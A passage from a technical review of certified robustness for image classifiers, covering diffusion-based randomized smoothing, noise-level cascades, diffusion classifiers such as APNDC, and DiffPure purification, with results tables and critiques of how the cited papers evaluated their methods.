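Some images stay recognisable under much more noise than others, so choosing the noise level separately for each image would help. But an attacker can influence the choice. Suppose a rule assigns σ = 1.0 to an image, and the votes give a certified radius of 1.2. A change of size 0.3 might lead the same rule to assign σ = 0.25. The certificate would then no longer apply, because it covers only the classifier smoothed at σ = 1.0.

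*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) states that the original theorem requires the predictions for the clean image and the attacked image to come from the same smoothed classifier with the same noise distribution. To try to meet this requirement, some earlier methods stored each test image they processed and kept the noise level fixed in a region around it. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) object that a system's predictions then depend on which images it processed before.

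### Trying the largest noise first

Jeong and Shin avoid the problem with a cascade, which tries the noise levels in a fixed order:

1. Smooth the image at σ = 1.0. If one label wins more than half of the votes, return it.
2. Otherwise, smooth at σ = 0.5 and apply the same rule.
3. Otherwise, do the same at σ = 0.25.
4. If no label has a majority there either, abstain.

Each level adds a chance of error, so Jeong and Shin divide the failure probability α by the number of levels tried. Each level also needs its own noisy copies, but on CIFAR-10 the cascade took only about 1.5 times as long as smoothing at one level, because it stops early for many images.

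A diffusion model makes the cascade easy to set up, because each extra level needs only another timestep. Sharing one denoiser also seems to make the levels agree more often. On CIFAR-10, the standard accuracy of DDS falls from 89.5% at σ = 0.25 alone to 80.5% as a three-level cascade. For classifiers that Jeong and Shin trained separately on noisy images at each level, it fell from 87.0% to 70.7%. When they added a training penalty for inconsistent predictions under noise, it fell from 84.9% to 57.6%, even though that penalty improves certificates at a single noise level.

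### How the noisier levels limit the radius

Suppose the cascade stops at noise level σₖ with the label A. An attacker can change the answer in two ways: by taking away A's majority at σₖ, or by giving another label a majority at one of the noisier levels, so that the cascade stops there instead. Jeong and Shin's Theorem 3.1 covers both. The answer stays the same for every change smaller than

R = min{ σₖ Φ⁻¹(pA), min σⱼ Φ⁻¹(1 − pⱼ,B) }

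where pA is a lower bound on A's probability at σₖ, and pⱼ,B is an upper bound on the probability of a rival label B at a noisier level σⱼ. The inner minimum runs over all the noisier levels and all rivals.

The proof relies on the inequality that also covers random base classifiers. For any label's probability p, a change of size ‖δ‖ can move σ Φ⁻¹(p) by at most ‖δ‖. A rival label with probability below one half can therefore reach a majority only if the input changes by at least a known distance. The levels below σₖ don't matter because the cascade never reaches them. If A gains a majority at a noisier level, the cascade still returns A.

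If the cascade finds no majority for an image at σ = 1.0 and stops at σ = 0.5, where the answer has probability 0.90, the σ = 0.5 level alone would certify a radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.90), or 0.64. But if the samples at σ = 1.0 cannot rule out a rival class with probability 0.30, a change of 1.0 × Φ⁻¹(0.70), or 0.52, might be enough to give that rival a majority, so the certified radius is only 0.52. A rival at 0.49 would reduce the radius to about 0.03. A rival at 0.05 would leave it at 0.64, because the limit from σ = 1.0 would be 1.64, which is more than σ = 0.5 can certify with 10,000 copies.

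A cascade therefore works best when the votes scatter over many labels at noise levels too strong for the image. The formula above is for a threshold of one half. Jeong and Shin also tried higher thresholds, which make the cascade move on to the next noise level more often. On CIFAR-10, raising the threshold to 0.6 increased standard accuracy from 81.1% to 83.9% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 21.7% to 16.9%.

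### What the cascade gains and loses

For ImageNet, Jeong and Shin used a vision transformer pretrained as part of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the transformer labels 85.2% of clean images correctly. They use "calibration" to mean the fine-tuning of the diffusion model described earlier.

| System | Noise levels | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
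|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS | 0.25 | 78.8 | 61.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DDS | 0.5 | 65.8 | 52.2 | 38.6 | 23.6 | 0.0 |
| DDS | 1.0 | 30.6 | 25.8 | 20.6 | 17.0 | 12.6 |
| Cascade | 0.25, 0.5 | 75.0 | 52.6 | 39.0 | 22.8 | 0.0 |
| Cascade, calibrated | 0.25, 0.5 | 76.6 | 54.6 | 39.8 | 23.0 | 0.0 |
| Cascade | 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | 69.0 | 42.4 | 26.6 | 19.0 | 14.6 |
| Cascade, calibrated | 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | 72.5 | 44.0 | 27.5 | 19.9 | 14.1 |

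*Certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent by L2 radius, from Jeong and Shin. Zeros mark radii beyond the ceiling set by 10,000 samples.*

Compared with DDS at σ = 1.0, the calibrated three-level cascade raises standard accuracy from 30.6% to 72.5% and certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 12.6% to 14.1%. Nearly all of this improvement comes from the cascade itself, since calibration adds only 3.5 points to standard accuracy and lowers certified accuracy at radius 2.0 by half a point.

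The comparison with σ = 1.0 is the most favorable to the cascade, because this classifier performs much worse than BEiT at that noise level. Compared with DDS at σ = 0.5, the calibrated three-level cascade is 8 points behind at radius 0.5 and 11 behind at radius 1.0. The two-level cascade seems to offer a better tradeoff. It matches or slightly beats DDS at σ = 0.5 up to radius 1.0, is less than a point behind at 1.5, and adds 9 points of standard accuracy before any calibration.

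The losses at middle radii occur because the cascade accepts the first majority it finds. Suppose the right label has probability 0.55 at σ = 1.0 and 0.95 at σ = 0.5. The cascade stops at σ = 1.0 with a radius of 0.13, although σ = 0.5 alone would certify 0.82. Jeong and Shin considered another rule, which evaluates every level and returns the label from the level with the largest radius. Its certified radius is half the gap between the winner's σ Φ⁻¹(p) and the highest such value for any rival at any level. If the strongest rival in this example has probability 0.30 at σ = 1.0 and 0.03 at σ = 0.5, the radius is (0.82 + 0.52)/2 = 0.67. They preferred the cascade because the other rule always runs all three levels and needs more samples to avoid abstaining.

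The cascade also turns abstentions into confident mistakes. Jeong and Shin measured this on CIFAR-10, comparing smoothing at σ = 1.0 with cascades that start there:

| System | No majority | Wrong label with a majority |
|---|---|---|
| DDS at σ = 1.0 | 43.8 | 7.6 |
| Cascade | 5.0 | 14.5 |
| Cascade, anti-consistency loss only | 4.7 | 11.4 |
| Cascade, both calibration losses | 3.6 | 16.8 |

*Errors in percent of CIFAR-10 test images, from Jeong and Shin.*

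Total errors fall from 51.4% to 19.5%, but confident errors almost double, because an image left undecided at σ = 1.0 gets two more chances to receive a wrong label. Jeong and Shin write that their fine-tuning can reduce over-confidence. The anti-consistency loss alone does, but the version they recommend makes more confident errors than the plain cascade. Someone who passes abstentions to a human reviewer might prefer the original 7.6% rate of confident errors.

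### Spending a noise budget over many steps

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, from July 2025, describes a system (ADDS) that looks at the same image many times during one run of reverse diffusion. DDS takes one noisy copy and never consults the original again. ADDS starts from pure noise and repeatedly pulls the diffusion model's guess towards the original. At each timestep the model produces its estimate x̂ of the clean image, and the system replaces it with

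(1 − s) x̂ + s x

where x is the input and s, the guidance scale, was 0.8 or 0.9 in the experiments. It then takes an ordinary reverse-diffusion step, using this mixture as the estimate.

Differential privacy can measure how much each step reveals about x despite the fresh noise. If an attack shifts the average result of a step by a distance a, and the step adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation b, its privacy loss is μ = a/b. Telling the clean and attacked images apart from the result is then no easier than telling apart two standard normal distributions whose means differ by μ. Over several steps the squares add up:

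μ² = μ₁² + μ₂² + …

If the total loss for an attack of size r is r/σ, a label with probability pA keeps a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ). This is the bound from ordinary smoothing, so the certified radius is the same.

*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) had already proved that splitting the noise in this way does not weaken the guarantee, even when later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Two copies of an image with noise of 0.71 count the same towards the guarantee as one copy with noise of 0.5, because 1/0.71² + 1/0.71² is about 1/0.5². But the theorem requires the noise level of every step to be fixed in advance, and the ImageNet diffusion model computes the noise level at each step from the current image, separately for each colour value.

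ADDS therefore uses a privacy filter, which keeps a running total for each colour value. The estimate of the clean image enters the next image with weight wₜ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ βₜ/(1 − ᾱₜ), so a guided step with noise σₜ adds (s wₜ/σₜ)² to the total. The certificate is valid if the total never exceeds 1/σ², a limit fixed before the run, and the system never uses x again once the total reaches that limit. After that, it can finish denoising in any way, gradually or in a single step.

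The comparison below adds ADDS to the earlier test of DensePure on 250 ImageNet images.

| System | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDS | 62.0 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| ADDS, one-step finish | 61.2 | 44.8 | 31.2 |
| ADDS, gradual finish | 58.8 | 40.8 | 27.6 |
| ADDS, gradual finish, five votes | 60.4 | 46.8 | 32.0 |
| DensePure, five votes | 61.6 | 45.6 | 31.2 |

*Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0, in percent, from *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*.*

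DDS is still the best at σ = 1.0, the strongest noise that most papers use. At σ = 1.5, ADDS with a one-step finish beats DDS by 6.4 points, or 16 images, without any voting. With five votes each, ADDS and DensePure differ by at most three images. The proposed explanation for the lead over DDS is that ADDS reaches the end of its budget with a less noisy image than DDS starts from, because part of the image already consists of the model's own predictions. Those predictions can be wrong, so a blurry dog may become a detailed cat. Under weaker noise, a single noisy image is clear enough that there is little to gain from risking such errors.

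The published algorithm sets the starting budget to 1/σ, whereas the proof requires 1/σ². The two agree at σ = 1.0, but at 1.5 and 2.0 the larger budget would reduce the effective noise on the images to 1.22 and 1.41. This may be a misprint, but if the experiments used the printed value, the only gains over DDS came from an unfair comparison.

### Choosing the noise with a second smoothed classifier

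In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, from December 2025, Sun and colleagues return to the idea of choosing one noise level per image and certify the choice. They smooth two models. The first, the noise estimator, predicts a noise level instead of an object class. It always runs at the largest noise level, and its votes determine σ for the image and a radius within which that choice cannot change. Ordinary DDS then classifies the image at the chosen σ and gives a second radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two.

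The certificate is valid as long as the noise level stays constant throughout the certified ball. Outside the ball, it can vary in any way. Sun and colleagues prove this with the same limit that Jeong and Shin used on how fast σ Φ⁻¹(p) can change, and they have checked their proofs in the proof assistant Lean. Both radii come from sampling, so each gets half of the allowed failure probability. This reduces the radius only slightly, from 2.290 to 2.288 at σ = 1.0 with 100,000 copies and an observed share of 0.99.

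The estimator's training data comes from roughly certifying each training image at every candidate noise level, using 100 noisy copies. The training targets are soft labels that weight each level in proportion to the exponential of its radius. If three levels give radii of 0, 1.6 and 0, the middle one gets 71% of the weight. If they give 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, it gets 36%, since choosing another level would reduce the radius only slightly. For ImageNet, this rough certification took about 42 hours on 128 graphics cards.

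The ImageNet system chooses between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, with BEiT as the classifier.

| System | Noise levels | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS | 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| DDS | 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Noise estimator, unchanged classifier | 0.5, 1.0 | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Cascade, fine-tuned diffusion model | 0.5, 1.0 | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
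| Noise estimator, fine-tuned classifier | 0.5, 1.0 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

*Certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent by L2 radius, from Sun and colleagues.*

Sun and colleagues report relative improvements over the cascade of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, which are gains of 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. The cascade is a point ahead at radius 0 and more than 8 points ahead at radius 2.0. Plain DDS at σ = 0.5, with no fine-tuning, beats the new system at every radius up to 1.5. The new system's certified accuracy is about 4 points lower at radii 0.5 and 1.0, but it reaches 17% at radius 2.0, where plain DDS at σ = 0.5 cannot certify any inputs.

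The noise estimator is probably the weak point. It has to work under the heaviest noise, even for images that it then assigns to a lighter level. If only 60% of its votes agree at σ = 1.0, the final radius cannot exceed 0.25, however consistent the classifier is. Its task also gets harder when there are more noise levels to choose from. On CIFAR-10, adding σ = 0.75 to the three usual levels lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 41.3% to 35.0%.

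The theorem allows a different classifier at each noise level, which suits fine-tuned classifiers that work best at the level they were trained for. Sun and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with one classifier for σ = 0.25 and another for σ = 1.0. Replacing both with stronger classifiers improved the combined system and required retraining only the noise estimator.

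## Diffusion models used directly as certified classifiers

Denoised smoothing passes the denoised image to a separate classifier, which may mislabel it. A class-conditional diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise from an image given its label, can classify images itself. A diffusion classifier adds noise to an image, runs the model once for each possible label, and chooses the label under which the model predicts the noise most accurately.

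### From noise prediction to labels

The derivation given by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, starts from Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / Σ p(x | y′) p(y′)

Here y is a label, and the sum runs over all labels y′. The difficult part is p(x | y), the probability density of image x among images with label y. Computing it exactly would mean adding up every chain of noisy images x₁, …, x_T that could lead to x. Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound instead:

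log p(x | y) ≥ E[ log( p(x, x₁, …, x_T | y) / q(x₁, …, x_T | x) ) ]

where q is the forward process that adds noise, and the average is over chains drawn from q. The right side splits into one term per timestep. Each term compares two Gaussian distributions for the slightly cleaner image xₜ₋₁: the true one, given x and xₜ, and the model's, given xₜ and the label. If their variances are equal, the divergence between them is proportional to the squared distance between their means, which in turn is proportional to the squared error in the predicted noise. Apart from a small constant, this gives

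log p(x | y) ≥ −L(y), where L(y) = E[ wₜ ‖ẑ(xₜ, t, y) − z‖² ]

Here z is the noise, ẑ is the model's prediction of it, and wₜ is a weight for each timestep. If all labels are equally common and the bound is tight, then

p(y | x) ≈ exp(−L(y)) / Σ exp(−L(y′))

The bound can also be loose by the same amount for every label, because a shared gap cancels.

In the two-value example, the clean value is +1 for one label and −1 for the other. Suppose the input is 0.2 and the noise, drawn with standard deviation 1, is 0.5, so the noisy value is 0.7. Given the label +1, a perfect model predicts that the noise was −0.3, an error of 0.8. Given −1, it predicts 1.7, an error of 1.2. With a weight of ½, L is 0.32 for the first label and 0.72 for the second, so +1 gets a probability of about 60%. Any other noise draw would give the same two errors, because they are the distances from the input to each label's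 clean value.

A perfect model of a larger collection behaves similarly. Chen and colleagues show that it compares the input with a weighted average of the images that have each label, and that low noise levels count most. This ideal classifier withstood every attack they tried on CIFAR-10. But the collection it modeled included the test images, so an attacked image was presumably still closest to its own original. The result therefore provides little evidence about how a trained model handles new images.

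In practice, the weights given by the bound work badly. In a 2024 follow-up paper, they gave a diffusion classifier only 44.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 94.9% for the weights used in training the diffusion model. Bayes' rule therefore motivates the method but does not fully explain its accuracy.

### Robustness under attack

Chen and colleagues first tested a diffusion classifier without certifying its robustness. They also built an extended version, the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC), which adjusts the image before classifying it. Over five gradient steps, RDC changes each colour value by up to 8 on a 0–255 scale to reduce the model's noise-prediction error, computed without a class label. This moves the image towards regions of higher probability under the model.

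The main attack was AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, with two limits on the perturbation. The L2 limit capped its Euclidean size at 0.5. The L∞ limit capped the change to any colour value at 8 levels, which still allows an L2 change of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image. Another attack, StAdv, shifts pixels slightly instead of recolouring them.

| System | No attack | L∞, 8 levels | L2, 0.5 | StAdv |
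|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training for L∞ | 93.4 | 70.9 | 69.7 | 2.9 |
| Adversarial training for L2 | 95.9 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 5.1 |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6 | 35.9 | 77.0 | 93.6 |
| RDC | 89.9 | 75.7 | 82.0 | 89.5 |

*Accuracy in percent on 512 CIFAR-10 images, from Chen and colleagues. Adversarial training means training a network on attacked images.*

RDC does well against all three attacks, while each adversarially trained network does best against the kind of attack it was trained on. RDC's 4.8-point lead under the L∞ limit is uncertain because the attack was not exact. Exact gradients through all five adjustment steps needed too much memory, so the attack approximated them by treating the adjustment as if it left the image unchanged. With only one adjustment step, the exact attack was feasible and reduced accuracy to 69.5%, slightly below adversarial training. The approximate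 attack gave 69.9%, which suggests that the approximation is good, but memory limits prevented the same check with all five steps.

The StAdv result also needs caution because the attack did not fool the plain diffusion classifier on any additional images. This could mean that the classifier is robust or that the attack is poorly suited to this defence. Two earlier classifiers built from generative models scored 0% under both AutoAttack limits, so using a generative model does not by itself make a classifier robust.

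### A certificate from smoothness

A stronger attack could still lower these figures. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, therefore looked for a guarantee. Their first result uses the noise that a diffusion classifier already adds, since averaging over noise limits how sharply the output can change. If an image has D colour values between 0 and 1, and the T timesteps have noise levels σₜ, the top label stays the same for every L2 change smaller than

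R = √2 T (pA − pB) / [ (√(2/π) + 2/√D) Σ wₜ/σₜ ]

In this formula, pA and pB are bounds on the probabilities that the classifier gives its two most likely labels, not shares of a vote. The proof bounds the Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which any label's probability can change. The radius is the probability gap divided by twice that bound, since the top label's probability can fall while the second label's rises.

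The certified radius cannot exceed about 0.39, even if the classifier is completely certain. On CIFAR-10, it averaged only 0.0002 with the original weights, 0.009 with equal weights, and 0.156 when all noise levels up to 0.5 were ignored. Yet the plain diffusion classifier had kept 77% accuracy against attacks of size 0.5.

The bound is loose because it assumes the steepest possible change all the way from the original image to the attacked one. Chen and colleagues searched for steep changes around CIFAR-10 test images and found no slope above 0.02, whereas a maximum radius of 0.39 corresponds to a slope of about 1.3. The search does not rule out steeper slopes.

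Ordinary randomized smoothing has a similar weak bound, √(π/2) (pA − pB) at σ = 1, where pA and pB are vote shares. This bound can never certify a radius above about 1.25. The usual formula is stronger because it uses the fact that a probability near 1 can only change slowly at first. It certifies a radius of 3.09 at pA = 0.999 and pB = 0.001. A diffusion classifier can use the usual formula only if it labels images that already contain smoothing noise.

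### Two classifiers for noisy images

The original diffusion classifier estimates how probable a clean image is under each label, but a heavily noised image is improbable under every label, so Chen and colleagues derived new bounds for the density of noisy images. Let u = x + σz be a noisy copy of the input, and let h(·, y) be the model's estimate of the clean image given label y.

The Exact Posterior Noised Diffusion Classifier (EPNDC) adds more noise to u, producing noisier images uₜ at levels σₜ above σ. For each pair of neighbouring levels, it compares two estimates of the image at the lower level. The first knows the noisy copy u:

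[ (σₜ₊₁² − σₜ²) u + (σₜ² − σ²) uₜ₊₁ ] / (σₜ₊₁² − σ²)

The second uses the model and the label instead:

[ (σₜ₊₁² − σₜ²) h(uₜ₊₁, y) + σₜ² uₜ₊₁ ] / σₜ₊₁²

For each label, EPNDC adds up the weighted squared distances between the model's estimate and u, then chooses the label with the smallest total. At σ = 0, u is the clean image, so the comparison reduces to the ordinary error between the model's estimate and that image.

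Choosing the weights is a problem here too. At σ = 0.25, the derived weights gave 67.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but setting them to zero for all noise levels up to 1.0 gave 82.8%. Chen and colleagues could not determine the best weights from theory.

The Approximated Posterior Noised Diffusion Classifier (APNDC) is simpler. It first denoises u in one step without a label, as DDS does. Then it adds more noise to u and checks how closely the model, given each label, recovers the same denoised picture:

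L(y) = Σ wₜ ‖h(u) − h(uₜ, y)‖²

The classifier predicts the class y with the smallest L(y). Chen and colleagues show that this approximates averaging EPNDC over many noisy versions of the denoised image, with only one extra call to the model. Their derivation adds noise to the denoised image, but the algorithm adds it to u, so the match is not exact.

Both classifiers use only the noisy copy, the known noise level and their own random numbers. The usual vote and radius formula therefore apply even if a bound is loose or a weight is badly chosen.

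### Results on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 experiments in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* used 512 test images and 10,000 noisy copies of each. The diffusion model was a class-conditional EDM network with 55 million parameters, trained only on CIFAR-10.

| System | Extra data | Standard accuracy | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of Horváth and colleagues | no | 83.4 | 70.6 | 60.4 | 52.4 | 38.8 |
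| DDS | yes | 88.0 | 73.8 | 56.2 | 41.6 | 31.0 |
| DensePure | yes | 87.6 | 76.6 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
| Denoising, then a diffusion classifier | no | 87.5 | 68.8 | 53.1 | 41.2 | 25.6 |
| EPNDC, 100 timesteps | no | 89.1 | 77.4 | 60.0 | 35.7 | 24.4 |
| APNDC, 100 timesteps | no | 89.5 | 80.7 | 68.8 | 50.8 | 35.2 |
| APNDC, 1,000 timesteps | no | 91.2 | 82.2 | 70.7 | 54.5 | 38.2 |

*Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent by L2 radius, from Chen and colleagues. Standard accuracy is for the system used at radius 0.25.*

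With 1,000 timesteps, APNDC beats DensePure's certified accuracy by 4 to 6 points at radii up to 0.75 and by less than one point at 1.0, using no extra data and a tenth as many noisy copies. Its certified accuracy of 70.7% at radius 0.5 is only 6 points below the plain diffusion classifier's accuracy under attacks of that size, though these are different systems.

The fourth row shows results for the alternative of denoising each copy and giving it to an ordinary diffusion classifier. APNDC's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is about 16 points higher, even with 100 timesteps. The ordinary classifier also uses low noise levels, where the denoiser's blur probably skews its choice of label. APNDC uses only levels above the smoothing noise, where the added noise hides most of that blur.

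The lead disappears at larger radii. The table omits DiffSmooth, which certifies 41.2% at radius 1.0 without extra data, 3 points more than APNDC. DDS with fine-tuning on hard noise later reached 46.6%. More noisy copies would help APNDC, especially near the ceiling at each noise level, but no one has measured how much.

A fair comparison with DDS would use the same training data, image resolution, test images and number of noisy copies. The DDS row above doesn't, because its transformer was trained on extra data. The row also comes from the DensePure rerun, which scored lower than the original. Chen and colleagues provide a closer comparison by running DDS with an EDM network and a Wide-ResNet. This version certified 76.6%, 59.8% and 41.0% at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so APNDC leads by 5.6, 10.9 and 13.5 points.

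Fine-tuning the Wide-ResNet on denoised images, as Carlini and colleagues did, narrows those leads to 5.5, 6.9 and 5.0 points, although that test used more noisy copies and the full test set. Giving the methods equal computation would narrow them further. On CIFAR-10, APNDC with 1,000 timesteps calls the diffusion model about 10,000 times per noisy copy, while DDS calls it once. DensePure, which calls it 400 times, reached about 50% at radius 0.75 with a Wide-ResNet in a small test, fairly close to APNDC's 54.5%. On small images with few classes, a diffusion model therefore seems at least as good as a separate classifier trained on the same data, but much of its lead over DDS may come from the extra computation.

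### A thousand classes

Each noisy copy takes roughly one call per timestep for each label, so with 100 timesteps it takes about 1,000 calls on CIFAR-10 and 100,000 on ImageNet. The 2023 paper avoided separate calls for each label by changing the network's last layer to predict the noise for every label at once, but that model needed its own training. Chen and colleagues wanted to keep the published model, so they used two shortcuts.

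The first is to use the same noise for every label at each timestep. Some noise draws are harder to predict than others regardless of the label, so if each label had its own draw, the correct label could lose because its draw was harder. With shared noise, the difficulty affects all labels similarly and mostly cancels when the classifier compares them. On CIFAR-10, using as few as 8 timesteps then left accuracy on clean images about the same. Cutting the timesteps from 1,000 to 100 lowered APNDC's certified accuracy by 1.5 to 3.7 points.

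The second shortcut, Sift-and-Refine, discards unlikely labels early:

1. Start with all the labels and compute each one's error at a single timestep.
2. Drop every label whose error exceeds the smallest by more than a set threshold.
3. Repeat at a few more timesteps with the labels that remain.
4. Compute the errors of the survivors over a larger set of timesteps, and return the label with the smallest total.

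Ambiguous images need more calls than images with one obvious label. Dropping the right label loses only one vote. Chen and colleagues also tried a fixed schedule, in which they cut 1,000 labels to 400 after two timesteps, 80 after five and 40 after 25, then chose one after 50. This took 5,800 calls instead of 50,000 and gave 58% accuracy.

### Results on small ImageNet images

Chen and colleagues tested APNDC on 512 ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, because they had no class-conditional model for 256 by 256. They used Sift-and-Refine and 1,000 noisy copies per image, a tenth as many as for the other systems.

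| System | Standard accuracy | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images | 45.5 | 37.3 | 26.6 | 20.9 | 15.1 |
| SmoothAdv | 44.4 | 37.4 | 27.9 | 21.1 | 17.0 |
| Consistency training | 43.6 | 36.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 | 16.6 |
| MACER | 46.3 | 35.7 | 27.1 | 15.6 | 11.3 |
| DDS | 41.1 | 37.5 | 30.7 | 24.6 | 21.7 |
| DensePure | 37.7 | 35.4 | 29.3 | 26.0 | 18.6 |
| APNDC with Sift-and-Refine | 54.4 | 46.3 | 38.3 | 35.2 | 32.8 |

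*Certified accuracy on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels in percent by L2 radius, from Chen and colleagues. Standard accuracy is for the system used at radius 0.25. None of the systems used extra data.*

APNDC leads the best competitor by about 7 to 11 points, but its small number of noisy copies limits the certified radius to about 0.62 at σ = 0.25. APNDC therefore needs stronger noise to certify a radius of 0.75, which lowers its standard accuracy to 43.5%.

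The DDS and DensePure figures are less reliable as a comparison. Both methods use a diffusion model that works at 256 by 256 pixels, so Chen and colleagues shrank each image and then enlarged it again. They do not state whether they added the smoothing noise before or after enlarging. If they added it before, enlarging would make the noise blocky, whereas the diffusion model was trained on noise that is independent at each pixel. If they added it after, the certified radius would apply to the enlarged image, where the same change to the picture is about four times as large.

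These results also can't be compared directly with the 71.1% that DDS certifies at radius 0.5 on full-size ImageNet, because the same radius is a stronger guarantee on a small image. If each pixel of the small image is the average of a four-by-four block in a 256-by-256 image, a radius of 0.5 on the small image guarantees a radius of 2.0 on the large one. By this conversion, APNDC would certify 46.3% of full-size images at radius 1.0 and 38.3% at 2.0, compared with 54.3% and 29.5% for DDS with BEiT. At radius 3.0 it would certify 35.2%, more than any full-size system described so far.

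No experiment has tested these converted figures. They also reflect an advantage that small images have at large radii, which benefits other methods too. For example, the network trained on noisy images certifies 26.6% at a converted radius of 2.0, while the original full-size network of Cohen and colleagues certified 19%.

### With or without a separate classifier

The main argument for dropping the separate classifier is that it often performs poorly on denoised images. APNDC avoids this problem by comparing one output of the diffusion model with other outputs of the same model. It also needs only one published model, and better class-conditional models should make it more accurate.

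A diffusion classifier certifies only its own predictions, not those of an existing classifier. DDS can pair an unconditional diffusion model with any classifier for similar images, including one with new labels or one available only through a web interface. A diffusion classifier can choose only among the labels its diffusion model was trained on, so adding a label requires retraining that model. It also cannot use the extra data used to train a classifier such as BEiT, which contributed much of DDS's accuracy on ImageNet.

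The faster diffusion models used elsewhere for denoising may not help. Chen and colleagues report that consistency models determine the kind of object at high noise levels and mostly refine the picture at low ones. At low noise, their outputs for different labels are too similar to be used to classify the image, while at high noise the image is too unclear. Sift-and-Refine reduces the number of calls but still needs well over one per noisy copy.

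Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required limits practical use, so the benefits are mainly theoretical. For practical use they recommend the original diffusion classifier, which they expect to be more robust because it can also use nearly clean versions of the image. Following this advice means giving up a useful certificate for robustness that has been measured only with attacks.

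### Features from a frozen diffusion model

A less compute-intensive way to classify with a diffusion model is to use its internal features. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) add noise to an image, run it through a frozen unconditional diffusion model, and take the values from one of its intermediate blocks. They train a small classifier head on those values. This takes one call to the diffusion model per image, regardless of the number of labels, and the diffusion model itself needs no labels.

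On ImageNet, a linear head labelled 61.9% of clean images correctly and 46.3% under a ten-step gradient attack. A head with an attention layer did better on clean images, at 74.3%, but worse under attack, at 39.0%. Yagoda and colleagues give no certificates and acknowledge that their results fall short of the best adversarially trained networks.

Some of the attacks used on CIFAR-10 appear to have been too weak. One linear head kept 49.2% accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack but only 5.0% under AutoAttack. An attention head scored 56.0% under AutoAttack but only 44.4% under APGD, a gradient attack that AutoAttack normally includes. AutoAttack should be at least as strong as any attack it includes, so the 56.0% probably overstates that head's robustness. The features depend on freshly drawn noise, which can weaken an attack that relies on a single draw.

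Follow-up work supports this explanation. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) report in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that the robustness drops substantially when the attack averages over the noise. They also found that, with the noise held fixed, frozen features resist small perturbations better than an ordinary network does but still need robust training to be competitive.

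Huang and colleagues therefore use the diffusion model's features only to train a separate classifier. They train it on attacked images, with an added loss that pulls its features for each attacked image towards the diffusion model's features for the clean one. This improved accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, both with and without attacks. The finished classifier runs without the diffusion model, but it also has no certificate.

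Frozen features could in principle support certificates. A head trained on them at the timestep that matches the smoothing noise would be a valid base classifier, and it would need one forward pass per noisy copy and no separate image classifier. Neither study tests this. The timesteps that give the best clean accuracy involve only a little noise, so accuracy at the usual smoothing levels could be much lower.

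## Diffusion purification without certificates

Adversarial purification uses a generative model to clean an image before classifying it, in the hope of removing any adversarial perturbation. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known diffusion-based purifier. DiffPure has nearly the same parts as DDS, but it doesn't take a vote over many noise draws or compute a certified radius. Its robustness is therefore estimated only by testing it against attacks, and later attacks have succeeded much more often than the original ones did.

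### DiffPure beside DDS

DiffPure adds Gaussian noise to the image up to a chosen timestep, runs random reverse diffusion back to a clean image, and classifies the result once.

| Stage | DDS | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the timestep | Match it to the smoothing noise σ | Balance removing the perturbation against keeping the object |
| Add noise | One Gaussian draw, with the image rescaled | The same |
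| Remove noise | One call to the diffusion model | 100 to 150 small random steps |
| Classify | Frozen classifier | Frozen classifier |
| Repeat | 10,000 times or more | No |
| Return | A label and a radius, or an abstention | A label |

*The two procedures compared. DiffPure's step counts are for its main CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests.*

Nie and colleagues measure time from 0 to 1 and add noise up to t* = 0.1 in their main CIFAR-10 test and 0.15 on ImageNet. Under these models' linear noise schedule, these times correspond to smoothing noise of about σ = 0.17 and σ = 0.26. On ImageNet, DiffPure therefore adds about as much noise as DDS at its lowest usual level.

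Running DiffPure on 10,000 noise draws and counting the labels would give a valid smoothed classifier, much like DensePure with one draw per noisy copy. A single run provides only one vote, which is too few for a useful lower bound on pA.

### The washing-out argument

Nie and colleagues argue that the added noise washes out the perturbation. Let pₜ be the distribution of clean images after noise up to time t, and qₜ the same for attacked images. They prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two can only shrink as noise is added:

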